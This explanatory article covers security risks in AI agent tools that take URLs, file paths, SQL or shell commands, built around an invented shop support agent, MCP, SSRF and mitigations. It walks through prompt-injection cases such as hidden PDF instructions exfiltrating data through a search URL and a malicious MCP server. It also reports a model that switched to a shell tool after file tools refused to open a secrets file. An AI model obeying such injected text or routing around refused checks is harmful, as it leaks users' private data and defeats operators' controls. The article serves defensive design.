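# Security risks of AI agent tools that accept URLs, file paths, queries or shell commands

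## How an agent's tool call works and who controls its inputs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function, written in ordinary code, that might look up the weather, send an email or restart a server. Each tool has a name, a text description and a list of parameters. The value the model supplies for a parameter in a call is an argument. Some parameters accept only a simple value, such as an order number. Others accept open-ended strings, such as a web address (URL), file path, database query or shell command. These strings make a tool flexible, because one function can do many different jobs, but they also give anyone who can influence them some control over what the function does. Most of the resulting flaws have long been familiar in web security, but the caller is now a model that composes its arguments from whatever text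 it has read.

The running example is an invented online shop with a support agent that answers customers' messages. The agent has four tools. `fetch_page(url)` downloads a web page, such as a courier's tracking page. `read_attachment(path)` opens a file that a customer has uploaded. `query_orders(sql)` runs a SQL database query on the shop's order records. `run_diagnostic(command)` runs a shell command on one of the shop's servers, for example to find out why the payment page will not load. Each tool has one parameter, which accepts free-form input.

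### From the tool description to the sink

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits and announces the fifth release of the specification, dated 28 July 2026.

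MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). The host is the application that contains the agent and communicates with the model. A server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host creates a component called a client, which carries messages only to that server.

A server can be local or remote, which affects what an attacker can gain. A local server is a program on the user's own machine. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, it runs with the same privileges as the client. Unless someone restricts its access, it can open any file the user can. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and usually serves many clients. A flaw in it can expose the operator's internal network or the data of every customer whose records the server can reach.

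Suppose the shop offers `query_orders` through an MCP server. The client first asks the server for its list of tools, and the server replies with a definition along these lines:

```json
{
  "name": "query_orders",
  "description": "Run a SQL query on the order database",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "sql": { "type": "string", "description": "The query to run" }
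    },
    "required": ["sql"]
  }
}
```

The last part is a schema, a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. Suppose a customer asks what happened to order 1182. The host gives the model the tool's definition along with the customer's message. The model picks the tool whose description fits the request and writes out the tool's name and a value for `sql`. The tool has not run yet, because a model can only produce text. The host reads that text, may ask a person to approve the call, and has the client send it to the server. The tool's code on the server then passes the `sql` value to the database.

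That last operation is the sink, the point in the tool's code where an argument takes effect. The sink is a network request for `fetch_page`, a file access for `read_attachment`, and a shell command for `run_diagnostic`. The result returns by the same path and is added to the model's context, where the model reads it before choosing its next call.

The design keeps the full conversation with the host so that a server receives no more than it needs. This protects privacy but makes security harder, because the server gets only a tool name and arguments, with nothing to show where a string came from. A query that the model wrote to answer a customer's question looks the same to the server as one it copied from a hostile web page.

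### What a schema checks

The schema above requires one value, a string. A query for the status of one order passes, and so does a query that deletes the whole table. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that defines tool calls, includes a similar example, a tool that runs SQL on a Google database and has a query parameter of type "string" with no further limit. A stricter schema, which requires a whole number or one value from a fixed list, excludes most attacks. This raises the question of whether the tool needs a free-form input at all.

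Security researchers trace such flaws from a source, where an outsider's data enters a program, to a sink, where the program uses that data in a risky operation. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the code of MCP servers for paths from source to sink and then tries to exploit them through a real agent. Its sources are the tools' parameters, and its sinks are the functions that run shell commands, send web requests or open files. A flaw exists if a value can get from source to sink and no code along the way checks it or makes it harmless.

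One of the vulnerabilities they found was in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer inside a container (an isolated environment on a larger machine). Its file-writing tool takes a path and the contents to write. The tool's code inserted the path into a shell command and ran it with administrator rights. A shell treats certain punctuation as the end of one command and the start of another, so an attacker could put a second command in the path and gain full control of the container. Nothing in the tool's description showed that it used a shell, and the malicious path was a valid string. Sun and colleagues note that the protocol standardizes the format of a call but does not enforce preconditions on its meaning, limits on privilege, or agreement between a tool's advertised behavior and its code.

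Their definition of a flaw excludes tools whose purpose is to run arbitrary commands, because such a tool is doing its job when it runs them. Under that definition, `run_diagnostic` has no vulnerability, though it is the most dangerous of the shop's four tools. A scanner that looks only for unintended routes to a sink would pass it.

### Who can influence an argument

The user can influence a tool call's inputs by asking the agent for something. How much this matters depends on who the user is. A programmer who runs an agent on a personal laptop gains little by attacking it. The support agent's users are members of the public, and the shop has no reason to let them choose database queries.

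Anyone who wrote text that the model reads can also influence an argument, even without access to the tool server or direct contact with the agent. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions when the model reads it. It works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The software developer Simon Willison, who helped coin the term in 2022, describes a case involving Salesforce, whose customer-management software lets companies put a public contact form on their websites. Researchers at Noma Security filled in such a form with instructions for an AI model. When an employee later asked the company's AI agent about that entry, the agent followed the instructions and leaked other contacts' email addresses.

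The support agent gets such text from nearly all its sources, including attachments written by customers and web pages written by strangers. Even the order database can be a source if it has a field for delivery notes. A customer could have typed an instruction there months ago, and `query_orders` would return it as part of an ordinary result.

A malicious tool server can influence the model more directly, because the model reads the server's tool descriptions before it makes any call. The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes such an attack in its guidance on the protocol, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Researchers connected one client to two servers, a trusted one for the messaging service WhatsApp and a malicious one of their own. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages, while the trusted server only answered the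 calls it received. To avoid detection, the researchers had the malicious server show a harmless description at installation and change it after the second use.

The model can also produce a harmful argument without an attacker. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, points out that a model that invents a detail about a tool's parameters may send private data to a public log. Willison lists deleting the wrong files as a danger separate from prompt injection.

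A model's persistence can cause trouble as well as its errors, though less obviously. When a tool rejects an argument, MCP recommends that the client pass the error message to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is useful when a date is in the wrong format, but after a failed security check it gives the model another attempt, possibly with another tool. Willison quotes an example from Antigravity, Google's programming environment, in which the security firm PromptArmor had planted hostile instructions on a web page. Two file-reading tools refused to open a file of secret keys. The model's reasoning log shows it concluding that the shell tool might work instead, since that operated at a lower level. The support agent has the same weakness, because a check in `read_attachment` does little to protect a file if `run_diagnostic` can print its contents.

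### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection lets an attacker put a string into a tool's argument. How much harm that string can do depends on whose authority the tool uses. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to misuse that authority. Suppose that `query_orders` logs in to the database with an account that can read every order. A customer is allowed to see only her own orders, but if she gets the agent to write a query for her neighbor's, the database will return them without her stealing a password or bypassing a login, because the tool's account is allowed to read them.

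MCP makes this mistake easy to commit. As Schneider explains in *Why MCP security is different*, the protocol does not by itself carry the user's identity from the host to the server, so a server with high privileges may act without knowing for whom. A deployment can add that knowledge, since the specification supports authorization on each request, but the NSA notes that authorization is optional and that many implementations omit authentication entirely. (MCP's own security guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack on servers that log in to other services on a user's behalf.)

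Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for the whole agent, whereas the confused deputy concerns one program. He argues that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. One of his examples is Notion, a note-taking and document service. A researcher hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. An agent asked to summarize the PDF would collect clients' names and revenues from the team's private files, then pass them to its web search tool as part of a URL on the attacker's server. The PDF was the untrusted content, the client list was the private data, and the search tool provided the outside communication because it accepted URLs as well as search terms. Willison suggested that Notion could close this route by no longer letting the tool accept URLs.

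The support agent meets all three conditions with two tools. `query_orders` gives it access to private data. `fetch_page` brings in untrusted content and can also carry data out, because each page request sends the requested address to the receiving server. Willison holds that the only reliable defense is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

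### The rule for tool code

A tool's code should therefore treat every argument as untrusted, whoever seems to have sent it. In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Syed (2026) writes that "MCP servers MUST treat all tool call parameters as untrusted." He explains that servers tend to assume arguments come from an authorized host that has already vetted them, but anyone who influences what the model reads can influence the arguments.

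The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has one author, is intended as informational, and expires on 3 December 2026. According to its front matter, it should be cited only as "work in progress", so its capitalized "MUST" is not binding. Parts of it are already out of date. Syed wants servers to refuse tool calls until an opening handshake is complete, but the July specification removed that handshake (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). He also writes that MCP has no normative security requirements, but the July specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. These problems do not weaken the argument for the rule, which depends on how models work, not on the protocol's version.

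The NSA's guidance, published in May 2026, takes much the same position. It recommends validating the inputs of every tool call against "well-defined schemas, expected ranges," and the context in which the tool will use them. It also says that each output of a tool or model "must be treated as untrusted input to the next phase of the pipeline". The NSA does not mention arguments in that sentence, but it applies to them because a model produces them and a tool then takes them as input. The guidance has more institutional weight than Syed's draft, but it consists of recommendations, not regulations. The agency wrote it chiefly for national security systems, the Department of War and defense contractors, and offers it "as is", without warranties.

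There is evidence that models are getting better at ignoring injected instructions. Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which 720 injection attempts failed against three recent Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode that screens the agent's actions. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such screening could catch an instruction to install a harmless-looking package that turns out to be malicious. The test also covered only one product with its own safeguards, so the result does not carry over to a shop that connects a model to four tools of its own. A more resistant model makes attacks rarer, but the code behind `query_orders` still has no information from the model about which strings are safe to run.

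Treating an argument as untrusted means that the tool must be safe for any string its schema allows, as though an attacker had typed it, even though most calls will be legitimate. The tool therefore shouldn't take the customer's identity as a parameter. The model would fill it in, and anyone who influenced the model could change it. MCP's security guidance handles a similar problem, stored data that belongs to different users, by having the server take the user's identity from a verified login token. Likewise, `query_orders` needs to get the customer's identity from the shop's own login system, with no way for the model to set it.

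## Deciding whether a tool needs a free-form input

The shop can take the customer's identity from its login system, but it deliberately made the SQL query a parameter of `query_orders`. Restricting a free-form input takes work, and some restrictions fail, so a designer should first ask whether the tool needs one.

### Designed power and accidental flaws

A review can easily confuse tools that run shell commands by design, such as `run_diagnostic`, with tools that do so by mistake, such as bytebot's file-writing tool. Sun and colleagues count only the mistake as a vulnerability. That makes sense for researchers who scan strangers' code, since they cannot know whether an owner had a good reason to offer a shell. The owner can know, and should have to justify any deliberate shell access and fix any that is accidental.

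The fix for bytebot is to write the file with the programming language's own file functions, so that the path never reaches a shell. Writing a file does not require a shell, so no business reason could justify using one. The fixed tool can still write to any path the model chooses. That ability is part of the design and needs its own justification, so a reviewer should fix the flaw first and then ask whether the tool needs it.

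To tell the two apart, a reviewer can list the sinks the code reaches and compare them with the tool's description. A sink that the described job does not require is a flaw. Simple scanners cannot make this comparison. One rule in the code scanner React Doctor, *react-doctor/agent-tool-capability-risk*, flags any file that defines an agent tool and also mentions a shell, file or network function. It does not trace data, so the match may have nothing to do with the tool's arguments. The reviewer has to check whether it does and then record an outcome, such as a waiver. A waiver, which in React Doctor's terms "is not a pass or false positive", covers an established failure and states its scope, who authorized it, the evidence and when to review it.

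### Six questions for a free-form input

The order of these questions matters because an early answer can end the review. If no task requires an input, reviewers don't need to estimate the damage it could cause.

1. Which task needs the input? In OpenAI's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who connect tools to ChatGPT, authors start from the outcome a user expects and work back to the information and actions it requires. They then look for tools that serve no documented use. "Looking things up in the order database" is too vague to count as a task, but "telling a customer where her parcel is" will do.

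2. Would a narrow tool cover the task? OpenAI's *Brainstorm plugin use cases* recommends the smallest implementation that can complete each use. It also tells authors to record what they left out and why, for example because the tool could not verify the necessary permission. Without that record, someone may later add the excluded use back as an obvious improvement.

3. What could the worst accepted value do? The question covers every string that the tool would accept, however unlikely. The NSA gives the example of a tool for mathematics with a parameter called "context". An attacker could use that parameter to make the tool read or write files, while the mathematics itself looked valid. The answer also depends on the agent's other tools, as in Willison's lethal trifecta.

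4. Whose authority would the value use? With the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, users granted the tools blanket access to act for them. According to the NSA, this let malicious or compromised tools read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. Permission for a single repository would have made the same arguments far less dangerous.

5. What restriction would still hold if the model followed an attacker's instructions? An instruction in the tool's description would not. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes guidance for building agents, and AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* lists as a common mistake any limit on tools that only the agent's own reasoning enforces. Limits in the tool's code, the database account, the network or the operating system do not depend on the model's cooperation.

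6. Who accepts the remaining risk, and when does the decision expire? For `query_orders`, this should be the person responsible for customers' data, who may not be the tool's developer. The decision needs an end date because tools change. The NSA warns that a server which users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval. A change to the tool's code, its account or the agent's other tools should also reopen the decision.

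### What can replace a free-form input

The narrowest replacement is a list of fixed choices. A tool that checks the shop's services could define its parameter like this:

```json
"service": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["payment_page", "search", "login"]
}
```

The `enum` keyword lists every value the tool accepts. The server rejects any other string, and the tool's code maps each accepted value to a check that a developer wrote in advance. An attacker who controls the model can choose which of the three harmless checks to run, but cannot add new ones.

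A fixed list of choices doesn't work for orders, because there are too many and new ones arrive every day. Instead, `get_order` can require a typed identifier, such as a whole number. This keeps SQL out of the argument, but a customer whose order is 1182 could still request 1183, which may belong to someone else. The tool must therefore check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

Files and web addresses often have no ID number of their own, so the server can issue a reference instead. When a customer uploads a photo, the server stores it at a path the server chooses and creates a random reference. It records the path, the customer and an expiry time alongside the reference. The model receives only the reference and passes it to `read_attachment`. The tool looks it up, checks that the same customer is logged in, and opens the stored file. Because the model never supplies a path,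 it cannot request a file outside the upload directory.

The July release of MCP encourages this pattern for a different reason. It removed the protocol's built-in sessions, and in the release announcement Model Context Protocol (2026) tells developers whose servers must remember something between calls to issue an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. In the Agentic AI Foundation's shopping cart example, one tool creates the cart and returns its identifier, and every later call to add an item or check out includes that identifier. The foundation also notes that each handle needs an owner, a lifetime and a way to be cleaned up, and that the protocol no longer provides any of these. The owner matters most for security because a handle comes back through the model like any other argument, so a server that checks only whether the handle exists will accept one that belongs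 to somebody else.

A reference is also only as safe as what it refers to. If the shop issues a reference for each link that a customer pastes into the chat, the model can no longer put private data in an address. But the customer chose the link, and it may still point to an address the shop's server should not access.

For databases, a developer can write a query template with gaps for a few values, such as an order number or a date. The model can fill the gaps but cannot change the rest of the query. If none of these options covers the task, the tool can accept free text and run it in a sandbox to limit any damage.

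Each option costs something in usefulness, in the number of tools, or in both:

| Option | What the model supplies | Usefulness lost | Effect on the number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices | One value from a list | Anything the developer did not foresee | Few tools, but each new choice needs a release |
| Typed identifier | A number or code | Searches by any other feature, such as "the blue kettle I bought in May" | About one per kind of record and action |
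| Server-issued reference | A reference from an earlier result | Anything the server has not already offered | Often one extra tool to list or create references |
| Template with parameters | Values for the gaps in a query | Questions that no template answers | Grows with the variety of questions |
| Free text in a sandbox | Any string | Little, apart from what lies outside the sandbox | One tool, plus a sandbox to maintain |

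Having more tools is a drawback because the model has to read their definitions and choose among them. OpenAI advises tool developers to test whether similar descriptions confuse that choice. Combining many operations into one tool that takes the operation's name as an argument reduces the number of tools, but it creates a problem similar to that of a free-form input, because a single approval then covers both reading an order and deleting it.

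### When a general tool is worth the risk

The case for general tools is strongest in programming. A coding agent runs compilers and tests, searches files and writes small scripts that it may use only once. Nobody could list those commands in advance. A shell also lets the agent combine programs in ways their developers never planned for, and much of its value comes from this.

Narrowing the tools would also improve security less than it appears to. Suppose a coding agent has a `run_tests` tool with no parameters instead of a shell. If the agent can edit the test files, it can put any code into them and run it, so the tool is nearly as powerful as a shell. The useful restrictions are on the environment: which files the process can open, which addresses it can contact and which passwords it can find.

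In a March post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation requests as friction and rely on sandboxes. To show the danger of a shell without a sandbox, the post describes an attack in which researchers combined a malicious event description in Google Calendar, a calendar server and a tool that executed code on the user's machine. The maintainers call the code execution tool the linchpin of the attack, and warn that any agent with unrestrained shell access is one injected instruction away from exfiltration. This is a strong argument against an unrestricted shell, but a weaker one against a shell in a sandbox with no private data and no network access.

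The argument for giving coding agents a shell does not apply to the support agent. A programmer needs the shell for the task itself and mostly puts her own files at risk, whereas a customer asking about a parcel does not need one and would put the shop's files at risk.

### Why an annotation enforces nothing

An MCP tool's annotations can include four yes-or-no hints about its behavior. `readOnlyHint` means that the tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` means that its changes may delete or overwrite something. `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside entities, such as websites. If a tool has no annotations, a client should assume that it can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. According to Model Context Protocol, clients vary in how strictly they follow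 these cautious defaults.

An annotation is a claim by the tool's author. When the designers of MCP discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The designers decided to call every annotation a hint and require clients to distrust it unless it comes from a trusted server. Suppose the shop marks `query_orders` as read-only. The client receives that label in the tool's definition, but the database never does. If the tool's database account has permission to delete orders, a deletion query will still run. Removing that permission protects the orders whether or not the tool is annotated.

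A false annotation can do harm because clients act on it. According to Anthropic's review criteria for its connector directory, a public catalog of MCP servers for Claude, the hints determine automatic permissions. Read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt the user. A wrong `readOnlyHint` may therefore let a bad call run without giving the user a chance to stop it.

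A tool correctly marked as read-only can still leak data. `fetch_page` is read-only because it only retrieves pages, but the address it requests can carry a customer's data to an attacker. `openWorldHint` should signal this risk to the client, but two OpenAI pages define the hint differently. *Define tools* applies it to tools that can affect public or external systems. *Plugin guidelines*, the rules for OpenAI's public directory, also include read-only web search. A tool author who had read only *Define tools* could reasonably set `openWorldHint` to false for `fetch_page`.

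Annotations are still useful between parties that trust each other. A company that runs its own servers can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation. It can also feed them into a policy engine, a program that checks each call against the company's rules. For example, the Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest a rule that blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. The engine enforces the rule, and it can tolerate some wrong annotations if it checks them against other signals. For guarantees, the maintainers point to network controls and sandboxes.

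### What directories and AWS ask of tool authors

OpenAI requires tool authors to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` explicitly to true or false for each tool in its directory. Its current guidelines no longer require them to justify those values, though they can add clarification in an appeal. An earlier version of the guidelines asked for "a detailed justification for each", and OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that the submission form would require explanations. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* still describes the justifications, but the current guidelines mention the change explicitly and are probably the better guide.

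OpenAI's reviewers compare a tool's annotations with its behavior. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer's post on the company's forum, quotes a rejection notice for annotations that did not appear to match what the tools did. If the server marks a tool as able to make changes, describing it as "functionally read-only" in a written explanation is not enough. The tool's author has to correct the annotation on the server and have OpenAI scan it again.

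Anthropic requires every tool to have a title and the applicable hint. Its FAQ lists missing annotations as the top cause of rejection, at 30 percent. Its directory policy also requires descriptions to match precisely what the tools do.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict general tools, in different ways. Anthropic rejects a catch-all tool that takes the type of web request as a parameter, and can therefore both read and write, even if its description carefully separates safe uses from unsafe ones. It accepts tools that take free-form queries or request bodies if the description names or links to the API they call. Users and reviewers can then see what the tool can reach, but this does not limit the query. OpenAI requires a separate tool for each operation and forbids a generic executor that gives access to operations its reviewers have not seen individually. It is unclear from the wording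 whether a tool whose only declared operation is "run a SQL query" breaks that rule.

Approval in Anthropic's or OpenAI's directory is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic scans submissions automatically and lists them as "Community" connectors by default. Its reviewers test each tool's function only for the "Verified" label. OpenAI rescans published tools and keeps the old definition in place until a changed one passes its checks. But calls go to the author's live server, and OpenAI keeps no copy of that server's code. If the shop gave `query_orders` a database account with more permissions, the definition would stay the same, so the scan would have no change to check.

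AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* covers organizations that review tools for their own agents. It recommends a documented review of each tool's interface, permissions, data flow and caller authentication before anyone makes the tool available. The registry then records the approved version, required permissions, data sensitivity, review date and expiry date. Agents can call only registered tools, and an automatic process removes those whose approval has expired.

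AWS warns against keeping the registry as a document that nobody enforces. It says that adding a tool to its own gateway, the service through which agents reach tools, does not restrict access either. Every agent that can reach the gateway can use the tool unless the customer adds a policy that denies access by default. Most of the implementation steps rely on AWS services, which the company has an interest in selling, but a small organization could keep the same fields in a configuration file that its host reads at startup. The file should also record which task needs the free-form input and why a narrow tool will not do, which AWS's list omits.

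### The test applied to the support agent

Suppose the shop takes the last 1,000 calls to each of its four tools and sorts them by the task they served. The numbers here are invented. The shop sorts by task because the model may write the same question as a hundred different queries. The log records only what the agent did with a tool, so rare but important uses may be missing. The shop should ask its support staff about those uses before it removes anything.

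Calls to `fetch_page` opened tracking pages at the shop's three couriers 643 times. A narrow tool, `track_parcel(order_number)`, can build those addresses from the order record. The other 357 calls went to 190 different sites, mostly for manufacturers' manuals and links that customers had pasted. No fixed list would cover them, so the free-form input passes the first two questions. The third is more worrying because the worst accepted address could point into the shop's internal network or carry private data out. The shop keeps the tool on condition that the code restricts which addresses it can reach and the host blocks the tool once a conversation has accessed order data or an attachment. A customer who asks about her order and then wants a manual will have to start a new conversation. Anything she typed herself can still leak, and the head of customer service accepts that risk for three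 months.

The decision is easier for `read_attachment`. In 991 of 1,000 calls, the agent opened a file that the customer had uploaded in the same conversation. In the other nine, the model had garbled the file name. A server-issued reference covers every legitimate call, so the tool doesn't need to accept file paths.

The log for `query_orders` has 901 questions about a single order and 81 requests for a customer's recent orders. Two templates cover these, and the login system supplies the customer's identity. The remaining 18 queries read many customers' records, mostly to find out how often buyers had returned a product. Return rates are useful to know, but they don't justify giving strangers a way to read everyone's orders. The shop can publish the rates on its product pages.

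The agent made 910 calls to `run_diagnostic` to check whether the payment page was responding, 62 to read error logs, and 28 for various other purposes, including three restarts of a service. No customer had the authority to order those restarts, but the tool's account had enough power to carry them out. A new tool, `check_payment_page()`, performs the most common check without taking any parameters, and engineers can handle the other tasks.

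The support agent now has six tools instead of four. The narrow tools cover 3,526 of the 4,000 invented calls, and `fetch_page` still handles 357. The other 117, about 3 percent, include the nine garbled file names.

| Tool | Decision | What the agent gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page(url)` | Keep for three months, with conditions | `fetch_page(url)` for varied sites; `track_parcel(order_number)` for couriers | Customers need pages that nobody can list in advance |
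| `read_attachment(path)` | Narrow | `read_attachment(attachment_id)` | References cover every legitimate call |
| `query_orders(sql)` | Narrow | `get_order(order_number)` and `list_recent_orders()` | Two templates cover 982 calls, and the rest read other customers' records |
| `run_diagnostic(command)` | Remove | `check_payment_page()` | No customer's request needs a shell, and the worst command could destroy the server's data |

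## Restricting which addresses a URL tool can reach

The shop kept `fetch_page` provided that its code limits which addresses it can reach. A URL tool needs this limit because its requests come from the server that runs it, not from the customer's computer. That server is usually inside a private network and can reach machines that are inaccessible from the public internet.

### Server-side request forgery

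In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address that the attacker could not reach directly. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of an application that downloads an image from any URL a visitor provides. If the visitor provides an address on the company's intranet, the application sends a request there and returns the response to the visitor. With `fetch_page`, the response enters the model's context, and the model may repeat it to the customer.

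*A10:2021* (2021), from the security foundation OWASP, lists server-side request forgery (SSRF) among the ten main risks to web applications. SSRF came first in a community survey, although it was relatively uncommon in test data.

A URL can point back to the machine that runs the tool by using its loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1 or `localhost`. Programs meant only for that machine listen there, and OWASP (2024) warns that they often require no login. A URL can also point to another machine on the internal network. The textbook chapter *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026) explains that such machines may lack authentication because outsiders cannot normally reach them. Its example is an internal database of security data with its login switched off.

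On a cloud server, the metadata service is another target. A program on a virtual machine rented from Amazon's AWS can send a request to 169.254.169.254 and receive information about the machine, including temporary credentials for the cloud resources the machine is allowed to use. This spares developers from storing passwords in their code. The address is link-local, so only software on the machine can reach it, but that includes `fetch_page`.

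An attacker can learn something even if the tool never returns the page. MDN notes that the status code or the time a request takes may reveal information about the target. For example, "connection refused" and "timed out" errors can show which internal machines exist. The tool should therefore give the model the same short error for every address it refuses.

### Capital One and the metadata service

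In 2019 an intruder used the metadata service to steal data from the bank Capital One. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) describes the attack, based partly on a source with direct knowledge of the investigation. The bank ran a web application firewall, a program that filters requests to a website, on AWS. A configuration error let the intruder make the firewall relay requests to the metadata service, which returned the firewall's credentials. Those credentials gave permission to list and read files in any of the bank's storage areas, far more access than a firewall needs.

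The theft affected more than 100 million customers. Capital One was fined $80 million and settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million, according to a June 2022 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, wrote that AWS had no built-in protection against a well-known problem. He suggested that AWS require extra identifying information in each metadata request, as Google already did. Amazon replied that the misconfigured firewall, not the underlying infrastructure, had caused the intrusion. Amazon was right that the firewall should not have relayed the request, but Johnson's proposal would have made the same mistake harder to exploit.

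AWS released a second version of the service, IMDSv2, later that year. In the first version, a program gets credentials with a plain GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page. In the second, the program must first send a PUT request to obtain a secret token, then include that token in a header (a line of extra information) in every later request. A tool that can only download pages can't send a PUT request or add a header. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that requiring only a fixed header would have been weaker, because many SSRF flaws let the attacker set headers as well as the URL.

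IMDSv2 also refuses to issue a token if the request contains the header that proxies normally add. By default, the reply containing the token cannot travel beyond the machine, but AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* tells customers to allow one more network hop on machines that host containers.

The new version protects a server only if the old one is off, and AWS left both on at first. According to the security blogger christophetd (2024), AWS changed this in its "Quick Start" launch screen in November 2023 and added a setting that covers all new machines in a region in March 2024. InfoQ (2023) reported that AWS would change its own default from mid-2024. Older machines can still be exposed, because AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* states that enforcing the new version across an account does not affect existing machines that have the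 old one enabled. Someone has to find those machines and change each one's setting. AWS provides a counter of old-style requests that shows whether any software still depends on them.

Google's metadata service still relies on a fixed header and denies requests without it (Google Cloud, *View and query VM metadata*). Microsoft went further in November 2025, when it announced that Azure customers can restrict the metadata service to programs on an allowlist (Shaik, 2025, *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*). According to Microsoft, an agent on the virtual machine intercepts each request, verifies it and endorses it with a cryptographic code. The agent identifies the program making the request, not the person behind it, so an attacker could presumably still exploit an SSRF flaw in an approved program. A URL tool should therefore not be on the allowlist.

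These changes protect only the metadata service. The shop's internal database and admin pages are still exposed, so `fetch_page` needs its own check.

### SSRF in MCP servers

The MCP server hackmd-mcp connects AI models to HackMD, a service for writing and sharing notes. GitHub's *HackMD MCP Server has Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) vulnerability* (2025), security advisory GHSA-5cg-6c7v-mmpw, describes a flaw in versions from 1.4.0 up to but not including 1.5.0. A client could set the address the server used for HackMD's API, so that organizations could connect to their own HackMD installations. But the server accepted any address, so an attacker could redirect its requests to internal services.

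An attacker could send the address to the server without using a model, by putting it in an HTTP header or an encoded part of the server's URL. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that such a server accepts requests from any client able to send them, not only from AI assistants. Because the address was not in the tools' parameters, a reviewer who looked only at those could have missed the flaw. It affected only servers in HTTP mode, which receive requests over a network. In the other mode, the server takes its input directly from a program on the same machine.

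Version 1.5.0 checks the address against an allowlist, which by default permits only HackMD's official address. For operators who could not upgrade, the advisory suggested blocking outbound connections with a firewall, filtering the header and the encoded value before they reach the server, or switching out of HTTP mode. NIST's *CVE-2025-59155 Detail* lists GitHub's severity score as 6.9 out of 10. The advisory describes what an attacker could do but does not report any actual attacks.

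Another server, mcp-markdownify-server, can be attacked through the model. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) explains that an attacker can write a prompt that, once the host reads it, makes the server's tools request addresses the attacker chooses and return the responses. One of those tools turns web pages into text, much like `fetch_page`.

Dangerous URLs can also come from another company's server. Versions of the agent OpenClaw before 2026.8.1 did not validate the video file URLs that an outside provider returned. According to the September 2026 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a malicious provider could return the address of an internal service.

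Checking only the tool arguments would have missed both the HackMD and the OpenClaw flaws. The check belongs in a single function that sends every outgoing request, wherever the URL came from.

### A sound check, in order

The following sketch shows such a function. The helper names are invented, and `require` stops the call if its condition is false.

```python
def fetch_page(url):
    for attempt in range(4):          # one request, up to three redirects
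        parts = parse(url)            # the HTTP client uses this result too
        require(parts.scheme == "https" and parts.port == 443)
        require(host_is_permitted(parts.host))
        addresses = resolve(parts.host)
        require(addresses and all(is_public(a) for a in addresses))
        reply = get(parts, connect_to=addresses[0],
                    follow_redirects=False, credentials=None,
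                    max_bytes=1_000_000, max_seconds=10)
        if not reply.is_redirect:
            return reply.text
        url = make_absolute(reply.location, base=url)
    raise Refused()
```

The function parses the URL once and gives the result to the HTTP client. If the check and the client used different parsers, the two could extract different hosts from the same string, and the check could approve a harmless host while the client connected to an internal one. OWASP's 2024 guidance refers readers to research on exploiting the URL parsers of popular programming languages. It also warns about character transformations, in which software converts an unusual character into an ordinary one. That conversion has to happen before the check, or the client may contact an unchecked host. The parser can also refuse any URL with a username before the host, since `fetch_page` doesn't need one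 and parsers may differ on where it ends. The URL should go to an HTTP library and never into a shell command.

The scheme is the part of a URL before the first colon. Some clients accept the `file` scheme, which lets a URL make them read a file from the server's own disk. According to MDN, most web applications need to allow only `https`. Restricting the port as well stops the tool from contacting other services on a permitted host, such as an admin page on an unusual port.

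A host allowlist should compare whole names. If the code only tests whether the host ends with `courier.example`, an attacker can register `badcourier.example` and pass the test. The code should also ignore case and remove a final dot, which does not change which host the name refers to. Permitting every subdomain of a host is riskier than permitting one exact name, especially if the owner lets customers create subdomains.

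The function then looks up the name's numeric addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS) and refuses any that are not public. It checks the number rather than the text in the URL because the same address can be written in several ways. The usual form is four decimal numbers separated by dots, but some software also accepts hexadecimal, octal or one long decimal number. A filter that looks for the usual form of the metadata address will miss the others, even though the client converts them all to the same number.

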